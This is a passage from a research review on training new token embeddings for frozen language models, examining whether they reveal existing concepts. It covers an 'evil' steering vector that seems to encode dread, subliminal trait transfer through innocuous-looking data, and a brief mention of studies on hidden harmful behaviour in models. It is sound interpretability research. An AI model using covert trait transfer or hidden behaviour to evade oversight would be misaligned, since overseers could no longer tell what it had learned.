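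isolation = (distance from the new word's state to the nearest ordinary state) / (median distance from an ordinary state to its nearest neighbour)

A value around 1 means that the new word's state is no more unusual than that of a typical ordinary prompt.

| Model | New word, frozen model | New word, after fine-tuning | 95th percentile of ordinary prompts, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 3.5 | 7.9 | 1.7 |
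| Gemma | 0.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| OLMo | 1.3 | 22.4 | 2.1 |

The fine-tuned models were trained further on reckless sports advice, with the new word as the system prompt. Their weights adapted to the word, so their high values partly reflect what they learned about it during this training. We can use only the frozen models to infer what a model represented beforehand.

On frozen Gemma and OLMo, the new word leaves the model in a state much like those that ordinary prompts produce. On frozen Qwen, the state is more unusual. On all three frozen models, however, at least one ordinary prompt moved the state at least as far in the new word's direction as the word itself did. This is consistent with the word drawing on states the model could already reach, but also with the word doing very little when it stands alone in a system prompt. Africa and Holmes had found that the word in that position had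 only a small effect on the frozen models' preference for reckless answers.

The experiments showed no link between a row's distance from ordinary embeddings and the isolation of the state it produces. After fine-tuning, OLMo had by far the most isolated state, although its row had stayed closest to "thing". An exact copy of "thing" that went through the same fine-tuning had an isolation of only 0.2 on OLMo. A random row was farther from the vocabulary than any trained row, yet its isolation was only 1.5 to 3.0. Three models are too few to rule out a weak link, but these cases are evidence against a strong one.

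In the fine-tuned models, the new word's state is ordinary at the first layer measured. It becomes unusual between 15% and 40% of the way through the network, and the separation is largest in the middle. The layers produce this separation, so a researcher who examines only the embedding would miss it.

### Turning intermediate states back into words

Researchers can also compare an earlier layer's activations with the output table, as the model does with its final activations, to see which tokens score highest. For each layer, Africa and Holmes listed the tokens whose scores rose most when the new word was in the system prompt.

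For the fine-tuned models, Africa and Holmes report that the new word raised "modern" and Chinese tokens for "originates from" and "began with" on Qwen. On OLMo it raised "originated", "Began" and "Popular", and later "French" and "France". On Gemma it raised only function words. None of these tokens is related to danger. The fine-tuning answers also contained historical background, and Africa and Holmes think the new word had become linked to it. If so, the method detected a real association, but one that fine-tuning had probably added. Activations at the new word's own position gave only meaningless fragments at every layer.

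The effect of a vector also depends on the model that receives it. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* loaded its trained tokens unchanged into a newer Qwen model. The average detection score rose from 9.9 to 10.7 but fell on 7 of 20 datasets. The average was 14.7 in the model the tokens came from. The vectors were identical, so the difference must come from the layers that process them. Researchers can tell from an embedding alone how far training moved it and which familiar words it still resembles, but they have to run the model to find out what it stands for or whether the model already had the concept.

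## Using a new word to check what a steering vector stands for

In the experiments so far, researchers chose a concept and then trained a word for it. With a steering vector, they already have a direction in the model's activations and a label for it, such as "evil", but the label may be wrong.

In 2026 a researcher used new words to check three such labels: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researcher steered the model with each vector, trained a new word on the resulting text, and asked the model what the word meant. The model described the "evil" word mainly as existential dread. From this and further tests, the researcher concluded that the "evil" vector is better understood as a "dread" vector that leads to evil answers when the model expresses it freely.

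### Making the vectors and the words

The vectors come from applying the method in Anthropic's *Persona vectors* to the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The model answers the same questions under two kinds of prompt, one that asks for the trait and one that suppresses it. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The method uses only answers that pass on both scores.

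The researcher then computed the vector *v* in the usual way, by subtracting the average for normal answers from the average for evil ones. Both averages came from layer 20 of the model's 28, where, according to *probing power seeking in llms*, Anthropic had found the strongest effects on persona.

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations made Qwen's answers to new questions very evil. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave them an average score of 92.89 out of 100. The researcher also asked Qwen about its behaviour while steering it, but the replies were slightly incoherent. This is a risk of questioning a model while steering it, because the vector also disturbs how the model writes its reply.

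A new word avoids this problem. The researcher switched the steering off and trained a word on pairs of answers, in which the steered answer was chosen and the normal answer was rejected. The loss was anchored preference optimization, which Hewitt and colleagues also used. The researcher then asked Qwen many questions about the word, usually forcing the opening of the reply because Qwen otherwise often treated the word as a spelling mistake. A language model condensed the replies into a single instruction.

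For comparison, the researcher trained another word on answers that Qwen wrote when prompted to be evil, without steering. As expected, this word came to mean evil. Only the word trained on steered answers came to mean dread.

Qwen also gave new descriptions of the words for the other two traits. It described the sycophancy word mainly as warmth. Its synonyms for that word were "crush", "smitten", "fascinated", "head-over-heels" and "heart-fluttering", which sound more like infatuation. It described the hallucination word as mysticism.

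### Projection

To test whether dread was really in the vector, the researcher needed a way to compare a piece of text with it. The unmodified Qwen read each answer, and the researcher averaged its layer-20 activations into one vector *a*. The projection of *a* onto the steering vector is

(a · v) / ‖v‖

This number measures how far *a* extends in the direction of *v*. Unlike cosine similarity, it grows with the length of *a*. Since steering is off while Qwen processes the text, a high value must come from the text.

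But a high value can come from something other than the trait in the label. Suppose activations had only three numbers, for harm, gloom and ornate prose, measured from the average normal answer. If the evil answers used to make the vector were harmful and gloomy, with an average of (3, 4, 0), then *v* would be (3, 4, 0) and have length 5.

| Answer | Activations | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and gloomy | (3, 4, 0) | 25 / 5 = 5.0 |
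| Gloomy but harmless | (0, 6, 0) | 24 / 5 = 4.8 |
| Harmful but cheerful | (6, 0, 0) | 18 / 5 = 3.6 |
| Harmful, gloomy and very ornate | (3, 4, 12) | 25 / 5 = 5.0 |

A harmless answer can score nearly as high as a harmful one if it is gloomy enough. The first and last rows have very different activations but the same projection, because projecting onto *v* discards everything at right angles to it. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a projection leaves out nearly all the ways two texts could differ.

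### Dread without evil

The researcher prompted Qwen in English to give answers that were dreadful but not evil, and compared them with the others:

| Answers | Evil score | Projection on the "evil" vector |
|---|---|---|
| Steered with the vector | 92.89 | High |
| Written with the new word | 80.21 | Highest of all |
| Prompted to be dreadful but not evil | 18.71 | About as high as for steered answers |

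The third row shows the main finding. Text with very little evil in it can lie as far along the "evil" direction as text generated while steering with the vector, so the vector can't represent only evil.

But this doesn't make it a dread vector. The prompt for dreadful answers was a single detailed description, while the original evil answers came from five fairly plain prompts. The researcher therefore also tried a single detailed prompt for answers that were evil but not dreadful, and these projected only slightly less strongly than the dreadful ones. The researcher calls this mild evidence that the vector represents dread rather than evil. It seems at least as good evidence that the vector contains both, or something the two kinds of answer share.

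The judge gave steered answers a score of 89.13 for sycophancy, compared with 55.37 for answers prompted to be "warm but not sycophantic". The prompted answers also projected strongly on the vector. A score of 55 is high for answers meant to avoid sycophancy, so either Qwen or the judge failed to distinguish warmth from sycophancy.

For hallucination, the projection stayed high but the trait score did not fall nearly as much. The mystical answers often corrected a false premise and then played along with it, for example by noting that President Kennedy never met aliens and then imagining that he did. The judge counted this as hallucination. *Steering at the Source* (2026), which extracts a vector for the same trait, defines it as fabricating facts to appear more knowledgeable or confident. An answer that openly labels its story as imaginary hardly fits that definition, so the judge may have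 been wrong. If so, the high score is weak evidence about whether the vector stands for mysticism.

### From the description to the vector

The argument that the vector encodes dread because Qwen describes the word as dread needs four premises:

1. The steered answers differ from normal ones because of this particular vector, and not because steering of any kind disturbs the model.
2. The new word captures what distinguishes the steered answers.
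3. Qwen describes the new word accurately.
4. Whatever the steered answers have in common is what the vector encodes.

The evidence that the word captures the difference is fairly good. Answers produced with the word score 80.21 for evil, and on average they project onto the vector over two standard deviations more strongly than the steered answers do. They are also more coherent than the steered answers, so the word did not simply capture the damage that steering does to Qwen's writing. It may still have captured only part of the difference, since its answers score about 13 points lower for evil than the steered answers.

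Qwen's description is harder to rely on, because models often describe their new words badly. The researcher partly avoids this problem because the test with "dreadful but not evil" uses only ordinary English. The idea that dread might matter came from the new word, but the test would have given the same result if the idea had come from somewhere else.

The stronger claim, that dread leads Qwen to be evil, still depends on Qwen's description of the new word. The evidence is that the word stands for dread and that its answers score 80.21 for evil. But if the word stands for both evil and dread, and Qwen's description mentions mostly the dread, that score is what we would expect. A simple test is to ask for dreadful answers in English without adding "but not evil". If these also scored around 80, dread alone would be enough to produce evil answers, but if they scored around 20, the description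 would have missed something essential about the word.

It is also doubtful that a vector encodes only one thing. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) reports training a single direction that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it is applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. If a direction can work like this, the claim "the vector encodes dread" is incomplete without the strength at which the vector was applied. We also can't assume that an "evil" vector splits neatly into a harm part and a gloom part, as it does in the three-number example.

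Hewitt built these vectors for the purpose by gradient descent, whereas the "evil" vector is a difference of averages. The experiments show that such directions exist, but not that the "evil" vector is one of them. Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to consider differences of averages more natural, since averages in such a high-dimensional space are odd too.

### The researcher's checks

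The researcher repeated the work with several random seeds and steering strengths, and for all three traits. The new words generally gave better trait scores and coherence than the vectors, and answers produced with them projected more strongly. The advantage is in the trade-off between the two measures and doesn't hold for every score, since the new word's 80.21 for evil is below the 92.89 for steering. The repetitions make it unlikely that the strong projections were an accident, but they only test how well the words work. A word could work equally well in every run while Qwen described it as dread in one and as something else in the next. The repetitions also involve only one model, and Africa and Holmes got very different descriptions from three models for words trained in the same way.

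The word trained on prompted data is a more informative check, because the researcher had computed the vector from the same prompted answers. If those answers were full of dread, we might expect Qwen to describe the word as dread too, but Qwen described it as evil. So the dread seems to enter later, either when averaging reduces thousands of varied activations to a single direction, or when that direction steers the model as it writes.

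As another check, the researcher made a second steering vector from the steered answers, using the usual difference of averages. It produced about as much of the trait as the first vector, but its answers were much less coherent, and they did not project as strongly as the new word's answers. So steered text does not improve everything made from it. The researcher suspects that training a word picks up subtle traces in steered text that averaging misses.

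The word differs from the second vector in two ways, though, because the researcher found it by gradient descent and it acts at the input. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) uses a set-up that could separate these differences. It freezes a model, generates text with a steering vector switched on, and tries to recover the vector from the text by gradient descent. A vector trained this way on the "evil" text would also come from gradient descent, but it would act in the middle of the model. Researchers could also compare its direction with the original vector's. They can't do this with a word's embedding, because it belongs to a different layer from the original vector.

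### Villains on stage

One reader objected that the "evil" answers used to build the vector sound like an amateur actor playing a villain. The reader argued that people who are really evil mostly talk like everyone else, perhaps with more sanctimony. If the reader is right, the vector may stand for melodrama rather than evil.

Other descriptions of such vectors support this. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that a model steered far along the "evil" direction writes that it wishes for "domination", that "resistance is futile" and that it wants Hitler as a dinner guest. In the definition in *Steering at the Source*, evil entities "derive satisfaction from human pain" and oppose humanity in everything they do. A model that follows such a definition will probably write like a comic-book villain.

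Melodrama would also explain why evil answers without dread and dread-filled answers without evil project about equally. In one of the dread-filled answers, to a question about becoming powerful, Qwen called power "a grim mirage" and "an ephemeral phantom". This language is gloomy but also extremely ornate. To separate dread from melodrama, the researcher could ask for dread in plain language and for cheerful melodrama, and see which projects more strongly.

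The vector could also come from less theatrical answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues give the example of a question about a neighbour's lost wallet, where the evil advice is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty. They extracted "evil" vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. All three vectors made the model more evil, but each brought out different aspects of the trait. The "evil" and "impolite" vectors also changed in parallel as the model learned, which may mean that the two representations overlap. If an "evil" vector made only from answers like the one about the wallet still produced a word for dread, the objection about theatrical answers would be much weaker.

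Readers had a related doubt about sycophancy. Some of the most sycophantic chat models have talked to their users more like someone in love than like a calculating flatterer, so "warmth" may accurately describe how models are sycophantic. The mistake would then be expecting "sycophancy" to mean calculated flattery.

Another reader concluded more cautiously that steering vectors contain a lot besides their intended concept, and that it is hard to train words that a model will describe faithfully. This reader also asked how strange the texts might look in the dimensions that a single projection leaves out. The researcher's plots can't show this, so dreadful answers and steered answers may lie equally far along the "evil" direction and have little else in common.

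Unintended content turns up in other steering vectors. *PERSONA* (2026) found that steering a model to be more nervous also made it more careless, with carelessness rising 18% as much as nervousness. A commenter on *steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* found that the vector in that post combined two differences between its contrasting texts, one involving the evaluator and the other the criterion, and tested each separately. The model scored 34 for Machiavellianism both without steering and with the original vector, but the evaluator part alone raised the score to 44 and the criterion part alone lowered it to 27.

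### The missing control

None of the checks tests the first premise, that the dread comes from this particular vector. Adding a large vector to a model's activations at every step produces states that rarely occur with ordinary text. Perhaps Qwen tends to become bleak and overwrought in such states, whatever the vector's direction. A word trained on the resulting text would then mean dread, even though dread isn't specific to the "evil" vector.

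To find out, the researcher could steer Qwen with random vectors of the same length, train a word on each set of answers, and ask the same questions about each word. Work on steering often includes comparisons with random directions, with mixed results. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) found a direction that makes models add disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI", while a random direction of the same size had little effect. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) used a direction built from six questions to try to switch off hidden harmful behaviour in 16 models, and it worked no better than random ones. In the example of automated grading, a random vector raised the score for power-seeking from 19 to 24, about a third of the rise that the original vector caused.

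The closest evidence comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that seems unrelated to it. For instance, a model told to love cats writes lists of numbers, and a copy trained on those numbers comes to prefer cats. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a steering vector and trains copies on the steered model's number sequences. It uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as the "evil" experiment, and rank-8 LoRA.

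The copies' activations always shifted in the vector's direction, even when the vector was random. But the copies took on a recognisable trait only when the vector could also produce that trait directly. For example, vectors for happiness and for talking like a pirate could do this, but a vector for baby talk barely could.

This supports the idea that steered text carries traces of its vector that no reader would notice. Such traces could explain why the word trained on steered answers projected so strongly and the word trained on prompted answers did not. But even random vectors leave them, so any word trained on steered text may project strongly, in which case the projection is not evidence about meaning. Blank and colleagues trained LoRA corrections spread through the model and found the effect weaker and less consistent when they trained all the weights, so it may not appear when only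 a single embedding is trained.

Their results also give some reason to expect that random vectors would not produce a word for dread, because the random vectors they tried passed on no trait. But they did not ask the copies to describe themselves, and a model made to continue a fixed opening has to give some description of a new word. If several words trained on randomly steered text were also described as dread, the description would be an effect of steering in general. If their descriptions were nonsense, or differed each time, there would be much stronger evidence that the "evil" vector represents dread, although the word might still stand for melodrama.

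## Does freezing the weights rule out new learning?

A simple argument seems to settle what a working word reveals:

1. Training a new word doesn't change the model's weights.
2. It changes only one vector, which is too small to hold much.
3. So whatever the word brings out must have been in the model already.

If this were right, every working word would be a discovery about the model.

Freezing the weights stops them from changing, but training could still put new information into the new word's vector, which is part of the prompt. A frozen model can use new information in its prompt. If someone pastes in an article about yesterday's news, for example, the model can answer questions about it because its weights already let it read. The vector is the only place training can put new information, so the argument that nothing new was learned depends on the vector being too small to carry it.

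### How much one vector can hold

An embedding of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 40,960 bits. Identifying one of 1,000 concepts that the model already represents takes only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The embedding's nominal capacity is therefore about 4,000 times what it needs to identify a known concept.

A frozen model might not be able to use that room, so Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much it can use. They put one trainable vector in front of a passage, froze the model, and trained the vector until the model predicted the passage from it. They counted a length as a success if the model got more than 99% of the tokens right, given the correct text up to that point. They also measured how much information the vector had supplied:

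gain in bits = log₂ p(text | vector) − log₂ p(text)

Each bit doubles the probability of the text. The passages came from published books and from lists of words drawn at random from a 100,000-word dictionary.

| Model | Numbers in the vector | Longest book passage (tokens) | Gain (bits) | Longest random list (tokens) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 396 | 65 | 501 |
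| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 128 | 740 | 141 | 1,026 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 4,866 | 792 | 4,541 |

The largest model reproduced a passage of over a thousand words from one vector. It did equally well on fan fiction published after October 2024, which it can't have seen in training, so it wasn't recalling the books. For each Llama model, the gain in bits was similar for books and for random words. The limit seems to depend on how surprising a text is to the model rather than on its length.

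The models use only a small part of an embedding's theoretical capacity. Pythia-2.8B, whose embeddings have 2,560 numbers, gained 740 bits out of a possible 40,960. But even 740 bits is 74 times what it takes to pick one of 1,000 concepts. Llama's vector takes up slightly more disk space than the text it reproduces, so it does not compress the text.

Sastre and Rosá (2025), in *Memory Tokens*, independently found the same effect with a stricter test, in which the model had to write the whole passage by itself. Of 20 passages of 1,000 characters from a recent blog post, GPT-2 reproduced none, a Llama model with about one billion weights reproduced one, another with about three billion reproduced seven, and Llama 3.1 8B reproduced all 20.

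So the claim about size is false, at least for models like these. A vector that can hold a thousand words of prose can hold a far longer instruction than "Be as concise as possible", the one behind the word for short answers. But it can't simply have memorised the 2,100 short answers that trained that word, because they come to about 190,000 words.

The random lists also show that the argument's conclusion is ambiguous. Nobody put a particular list of random words into Llama before the experiment, yet the frozen weights produce the list when given the right vector, and would have done so before the vector was trained. If "already in the model" means only that some input would produce a behaviour, then everything a frozen model can be made to do is already in it, and we learn nothing about concepts from the conclusion.

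These experiments show what a vector can do when it is trained to memorise one text. They don't show that words for flattery or brevity work the same way, and there is some reason to doubt it. Sastre and Rosá could not get the model to do anything with a stored text except recite it, although they suspect fine-tuning the model would help. Kuratov and colleagues trained many vectors for the same 64-token passage from different random starts. The vectors ended up scattered, often no more similar to each other than to vectors for other passages, and points on the line between two of them gave errors. A word that works in new questions and partly responds to "not" does something these vectors could not.

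### Facts from a model that knows none

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tested directly whether a trained prompt can supply content that the model lacks. They gave BERT, which fills in blanks, a benchmark of facts in 41 categories, with questions such as "Dante was born in ___". With prompts written by people, BERT filled in 31.1% of the blanks correctly. They then trained a few vectors for each category on other facts of the same kind, and accuracy rose to 48.6%.

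This may partly reflect patterns in the training data, so it doesn't necessarily mean that BERT knew more facts than people had thought. The training and test facts didn't overlap, and learning that Dante was born in Florence tells you nothing about where John Donne was born. But some answers were much more common than others. In the native language category, 60% of the answers were French, and in the continent category, 72% were Antarctica. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training data got 17.3% of the test right without using a language model.

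To test whether the vectors had learned such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained them on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had no training on text. On a slightly reduced version of the test, the prompts scored 50.8% with the real BERT and 19.9% with the random one. Nearly all the correct answers with random weights came from giving the most common answer. This takes very little capacity, because specifying one of the roughly 29,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary takes about 15 bits.

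The real BERT evidently contributed a great deal too. Zhong and colleagues called a fact "easy" if simple models could predict it from the training data and "hard" if they couldn't. The trained vectors raised accuracy from 41.5% with human-written prompts to 75.6% on the easy facts, and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the hard ones. With them, BERT correctly named Ottawa as the city where the Canadian prime minister William Lyon Mackenzie King worked, though the most common answer in that category was London. But it also wrongly placed Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, in Antarctica.

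So training did both things at once, and the total score can't separate them. A cleverer method might also be able to predict some of the hard facts from the training data. A 2023 survey of this research, *Give Me the Facts!*, still called it unclear whether better scores from optimised prompts come from new knowledge leaking into the model. In a related experiment, *Probing via Prompting* trained a prompt on a GPT-2 with random weights. The prompt barely beat always giving the most common label, which suggests that it had mostly learned that label.

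The same test would be less informative for a word like the one for flattery. A model with random weights can't write a sentence, so it would fail completely, but this would show only that flattery requires the ability to write, not that the trained model had a concept of flattery.

### The theory that prompts select

A vector can hold a lot of information, but several researchers think trained prompts mainly bring out abilities a model already has. The best-known theoretical argument for this view is in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023), although the paper starts with a result that suggests the opposite.

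They prove that one vector can specify any rule whatever for turning an input token into an output token, provided that somebody has built the weights for this purpose. Take a vocabulary of four tokens, numbered 1 to 4, and the rule that turns 1 into 2, 2 into 3, 3 into 4 and 4 into 1. The vector that encodes it is

(2/4, 3/4, 4/4, 1/4)

The weights contain a procedure for looking up answers stored in the vector. They use the input token to find a position in the vector, read the number there, and output the matching token. An ordinary token could select at most 4 rules in this model, while a vector can specify all 4⁴ = 256.

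Nobody builds real language models this way, and Petrov and colleagues argue that ordinary weights restrict a prompt severely. Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which each position in a layer takes information from other positions. Each position distributes shares of attention that add up to one. Suppose "tomato" gives 60% of its attention to "salad" and 20% to "fork". If a trained vector at the front of the text attracts half of the attention, those shares fall to 30% and 10%, but "salad" still gets three times as much as "fork". If *a* is the share that the trained vector attracts, *v* is what it contributes and *t* is the old output, then

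new output = a · v + (1 − a) · t

The trained vector can dilute the layer's original output and add to it, but it can't shift the layer's attention from one word of the text to another.

Petrov and colleagues illustrate this with a small Transformer trained only to sort numbers in ascending order. Ordinary fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order, but training a prefix did not, because the model still attended to the smallest numbers first. They conclude that trained prompts can bring out or combine skills from the original training but may not be able to teach entirely new ones.

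The proof applies less neatly to new words than this conclusion suggests. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the restriction holds within one layer. A prefix changes the output of the lower layers, which can change where the higher layers attend. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) also describes the limit as shown for Transformers with one or a few layers. The word's position matters too. In "How do I get promoted? Give me a [new word] answer", the word follows the question, so after the first layer its activations depend on the question and its contribution is no longer fixed. Petrov and colleagues say their result doesn't cover vectors placed after the user's text, unless training also sets them at every layer.

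But a new word is less powerful than the prefixes they studied, which have separately trained vectors at each layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced such prefixes, found that performance dropped significantly when only the input vectors were trained.

Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. A model trained on many kinds of text has to infer from the first few words which kind it has been given. On this view, a prompt is evidence that raises the probability the model assigns to one particular task among those it was trained on.

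They tested the idea on coin flips. They trained small networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, then looked for prompts that would make the networks predict one coin that lands heads 20% of the time. For a network trained like this, the ideal estimate after some flips is

(heads + 1) / (flips + 2)

A prompt of six ordinary flips can't produce the right estimate, because one head gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%. Six trained vectors did produce optimal predictions, beating the best possible sequence of six flips. Trained vectors can therefore put a model into a state that no ordinary prompt of the same length can, even when the task is familiar.

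The next task was to predict flips of a coin that lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both equally likely at the start. A good predictor should quickly favor one of the two, since three heads in a row make the 80% coin 64 times as likely as the 20% coin. But the networks had learned to keep one central estimate and adjust it gradually. Trained vectors improved their predictions without making them optimal, while changing the weights could solve the problem. Both coins had been in the training data, so a prompt can fail even when the model has been trained on every part of the task.

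Trained vectors also made networks with random weights predict well, although such networks have no learned tasks to choose from. Genewein and colleagues accept that this involves a mechanism their theory leaves out. The effect may be modest, because predicting a single coin well requires only a constant probability, much as Zhong and colleagues' prompts required only a constant answer.

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) also provides direct evidence for selection inside trained models. It identified neurons that encode the skills a task needs while a trained prompt is in use. It also found that these neurons had formed during the model's original training, so a prompt that relies on them uses skills the model already had.

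Theory and experiment suggest that trained prompts often select something the model has already learned, and that they struggle with some new tasks. This is too weak to support the argument, because it doesn't guarantee that a particular trained word has selected anything. The theory is also hard to apply to large models, where it would be most useful. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is difficult to say which tasks are really new to such a model, because nobody knows exactly what its training covered.

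### Words learned from definitions

The Concept Tokens experiments of Sastre and Rosá are a hard case, because training gives the word plenty of content and never shows the behaviour. Their word for hallucinations, for example, learned only from 20 paragraphs of definitions. These are the full results of the test on Llama 3.1 8B, including two prompts without the new word:

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct among attempted |
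|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate [new word] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| All 20 definitions, then "Do not generate hallucinations" | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |
| Generate [new word] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |

Prompts that forbid the new word, the English word or the full definitions have nearly the same effect. The new word may select what Llama already associates with "hallucinations", and the definitions may add little. But all three prompts might just make the model more cautious, and the score would be similar if the new word meant "mistakes" or "guesses".

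The new word and the full definitions led to almost identical totals but often to different outcomes on the same question, which is some reason for caution. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.35. The evidence from asking the model to hallucinate is weaker still. The hallucination rate rose by 2.5 points, which could easily be chance with 1,000 questions, and the model also declined to answer more often than without any instruction.

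Sastre and Rosá got a different result with their second concept, recasting, which is a language-teaching technique. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher replies "She likes reading" and carries on with the conversation, without pointing out the mistake. Sastre and Rosá trained a word on eight definitions of recasting and tested it on answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 with mistakes and 91 without.

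| System prompt | Recasts when there is a mistake | Points out the mistake | Recasts when there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 23.3% | 23.7% | 7.7% |
| Use [new word] | 62.3% | 26.0% | 40.7% |
| Use recasting | 16.7% | 78.1% | 41.8% |
| All eight definitions, then "Use recasting" | 94.0% | 5.6% | 82.4% |

Here the English word "recasting" mostly makes Llama correct pupils openly, which the technique is meant to avoid. The new word has a different effect, so it can't just be another name for whatever Llama associates with "recasting". The definitions must have contributed something, though perhaps not the skill itself. Llama can rephrase a sentence, since it recasts 94% of mistakes when it has read the definitions. The training may have connected the new word to an ability that the English name doesn't trigger, or taught the model how to combine correcting with conversing.

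The new word also interfered less with the rest of the prompt. The model asked a follow-up question, as instructed, 98% of the time with the new word and 63% of the time with the full definitions.

The clearest comparison comes from Sastre and Rosá, who trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, a landmark in Montevideo that they had a language model invent. They then gave Llama ten prompts about each tower.

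With the Eiffel Tower word, Llama named the builder and the city, summarised the main facts and completed analogies. With the Austral Tower word, it placed the tower in Montevideo and wrote sensibly about a famous landmark, but it made up the builder, height and construction date. Even the location was unreliable, since Llama gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo when prompted about it less directly.

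The Eiffel Tower article presumably names the builder too, so a correct answer alone would not show where the fact came from. But both words had the same kind of training, and only one gave access to reliable facts. This difference is good evidence of selection, because the most plausible reason for it is that Llama's weights already contained the facts about the Eiffel Tower.

Sastre and Rosá conclude that such words carry general meaning rather than reliable facts. That is true of these two words, but it is not a limit on what a vector can store. They trained the tower words for only three passes through the articles, compared with at least 200 passes for the words for hallucinations and recasting. The invented article is also much longer than any text reproduced from a single vector. A builder's name, a height and a date would take only perhaps a hundred bits, and the same researchers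 had already stored whole paragraphs in one vector of the same model. Llama might well have given the right height if they had trained the word on a page of facts until the model could recite them. The vector already stores at least one new fact, the tower's location, since no earlier text can have put the Austral Tower in Montevideo.

### New operations on digits

Berthon and colleagues tried to teach new skills through words, so their work is the most direct challenge to the idea that a word can only select abilities the model already has. Their earlier XNOR example shows why a harder task is needed. A vector could store the whole rule in four bits, one for each possible pair of inputs, so a good score would be weak evidence of what the model had represented.

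For their main experiment they therefore used strings of digits. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on seven operations: sorting in ascending or descending order, adding 1 to every digit, subtracting 1, reversing the string, marking odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, and leaving the string unchanged. The model also learned to do two or three of these in a row. Then they froze it and trained words for two operations it had not been taught. SHIFT moves the last digit to the front, so 472 becomes 247. INV-POL marks odd digits as 0 and even digits as 1, so 472 becomes 101.

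Each word consisted of 20 vectors and learned from 100,000 examples, in which the new operation appeared alone or with one or two old ones. One old operation never appeared in these examples. The researchers then asked for the new operation together with the missing one:

| Operation missing from the word's training | Accuracy with SHIFT | Accuracy with INV-POL |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 92% | 88% |
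| Subtract 1 | 87% | 86% |
| Leave unchanged | 87% | 89% |
| Mark odd and even | 70% | 91% |
| Sort ascending | 52% | 73% |
| Sort descending | 46% | 80% |
| Average | 72% | 85% |

The frozen model scored between 75% and 100% on pairs of old operations, depending on string length, so the best of these results are close to its ceiling. They can't come from a stored list of answers, because there are 100 million possible eight-digit strings. On combinations that appeared in training, the new words, a soft prompt of 20 vectors and LoRA all scored close to 100%. On the missing operations, the new words did best and LoRA did worst.

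The results for SHIFT and sorting are weaker than they look. If the model shifts 963 first and then sorts it, the answer is 369, the same as sorting alone would give. The shift affects the answer only when sorting comes first. The test used both orders equally often, so a model that ignored SHIFT would score around 50%, close to the 52% and 46% in the table. SHIFT combines well with adding and subtracting, but there is little sign that it combines with sorting.

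INV-POL may not be very new either. Adding 1 to each digit (with 9 becoming 0) turns odd digits even and even digits odd. So the model could add 1 to each digit of 472, giving 583, and then mark odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, giving 101, which is the answer for INV-POL. The frozen model could already do both steps and had been trained to carry out operations in sequence, so the new word may only have to specify these two in order. Choosing an ordered pair from seven operations takes less than six bits.

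For strings of three or more digits, no sequence of the seven operations produces SHIFT, which moves the last digit to the front and keeps the others in order. SHIFT is therefore the better candidate for something new, and we would expect its lower average if the model had fewer ready-made parts for it. But programs often rotate lists, and Qwen had been trained on a great deal of text and code before it was taught the seven operations. It may have learned rotation from that earlier training, which the experiment does not control.

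The researchers also varied the number of vectors per word from 1 to 200, with adding 1 as the missing operation. Words with five or more vectors were nearly perfect on combinations like those in training. Accuracy on the missing operation rose with the number of vectors at first, then fell above 20. Berthon and colleagues suggest that limited capacity forces training to capture the skill itself, while a word with excess capacity is fitted to the particular combinations in the training data. If so, keeping a word's capacity small is useful, even though it doesn't guarantee that the content was already in the model.

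The training examples also mattered. When the training for INV-POL included only the operation by itself, accuracy with a missing operation averaged 36%, and it was zero with adding or subtracting. The average was 85% when the training included combinations of up to three. A frozen model's ability to combine operations doesn't automatically extend to a new word, so a new word's failure to combine with other operations is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

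In another experiment, the researchers trained words for two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism, that a Llama model with three billion weights used poorly. Given both words, the model could write short texts that contained both forms, though it had never been trained on the pair. But the prompts also included a definition and an example of each form, so the model didn't have to get the whole meaning from the words.

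### Selecting, assembling and storing

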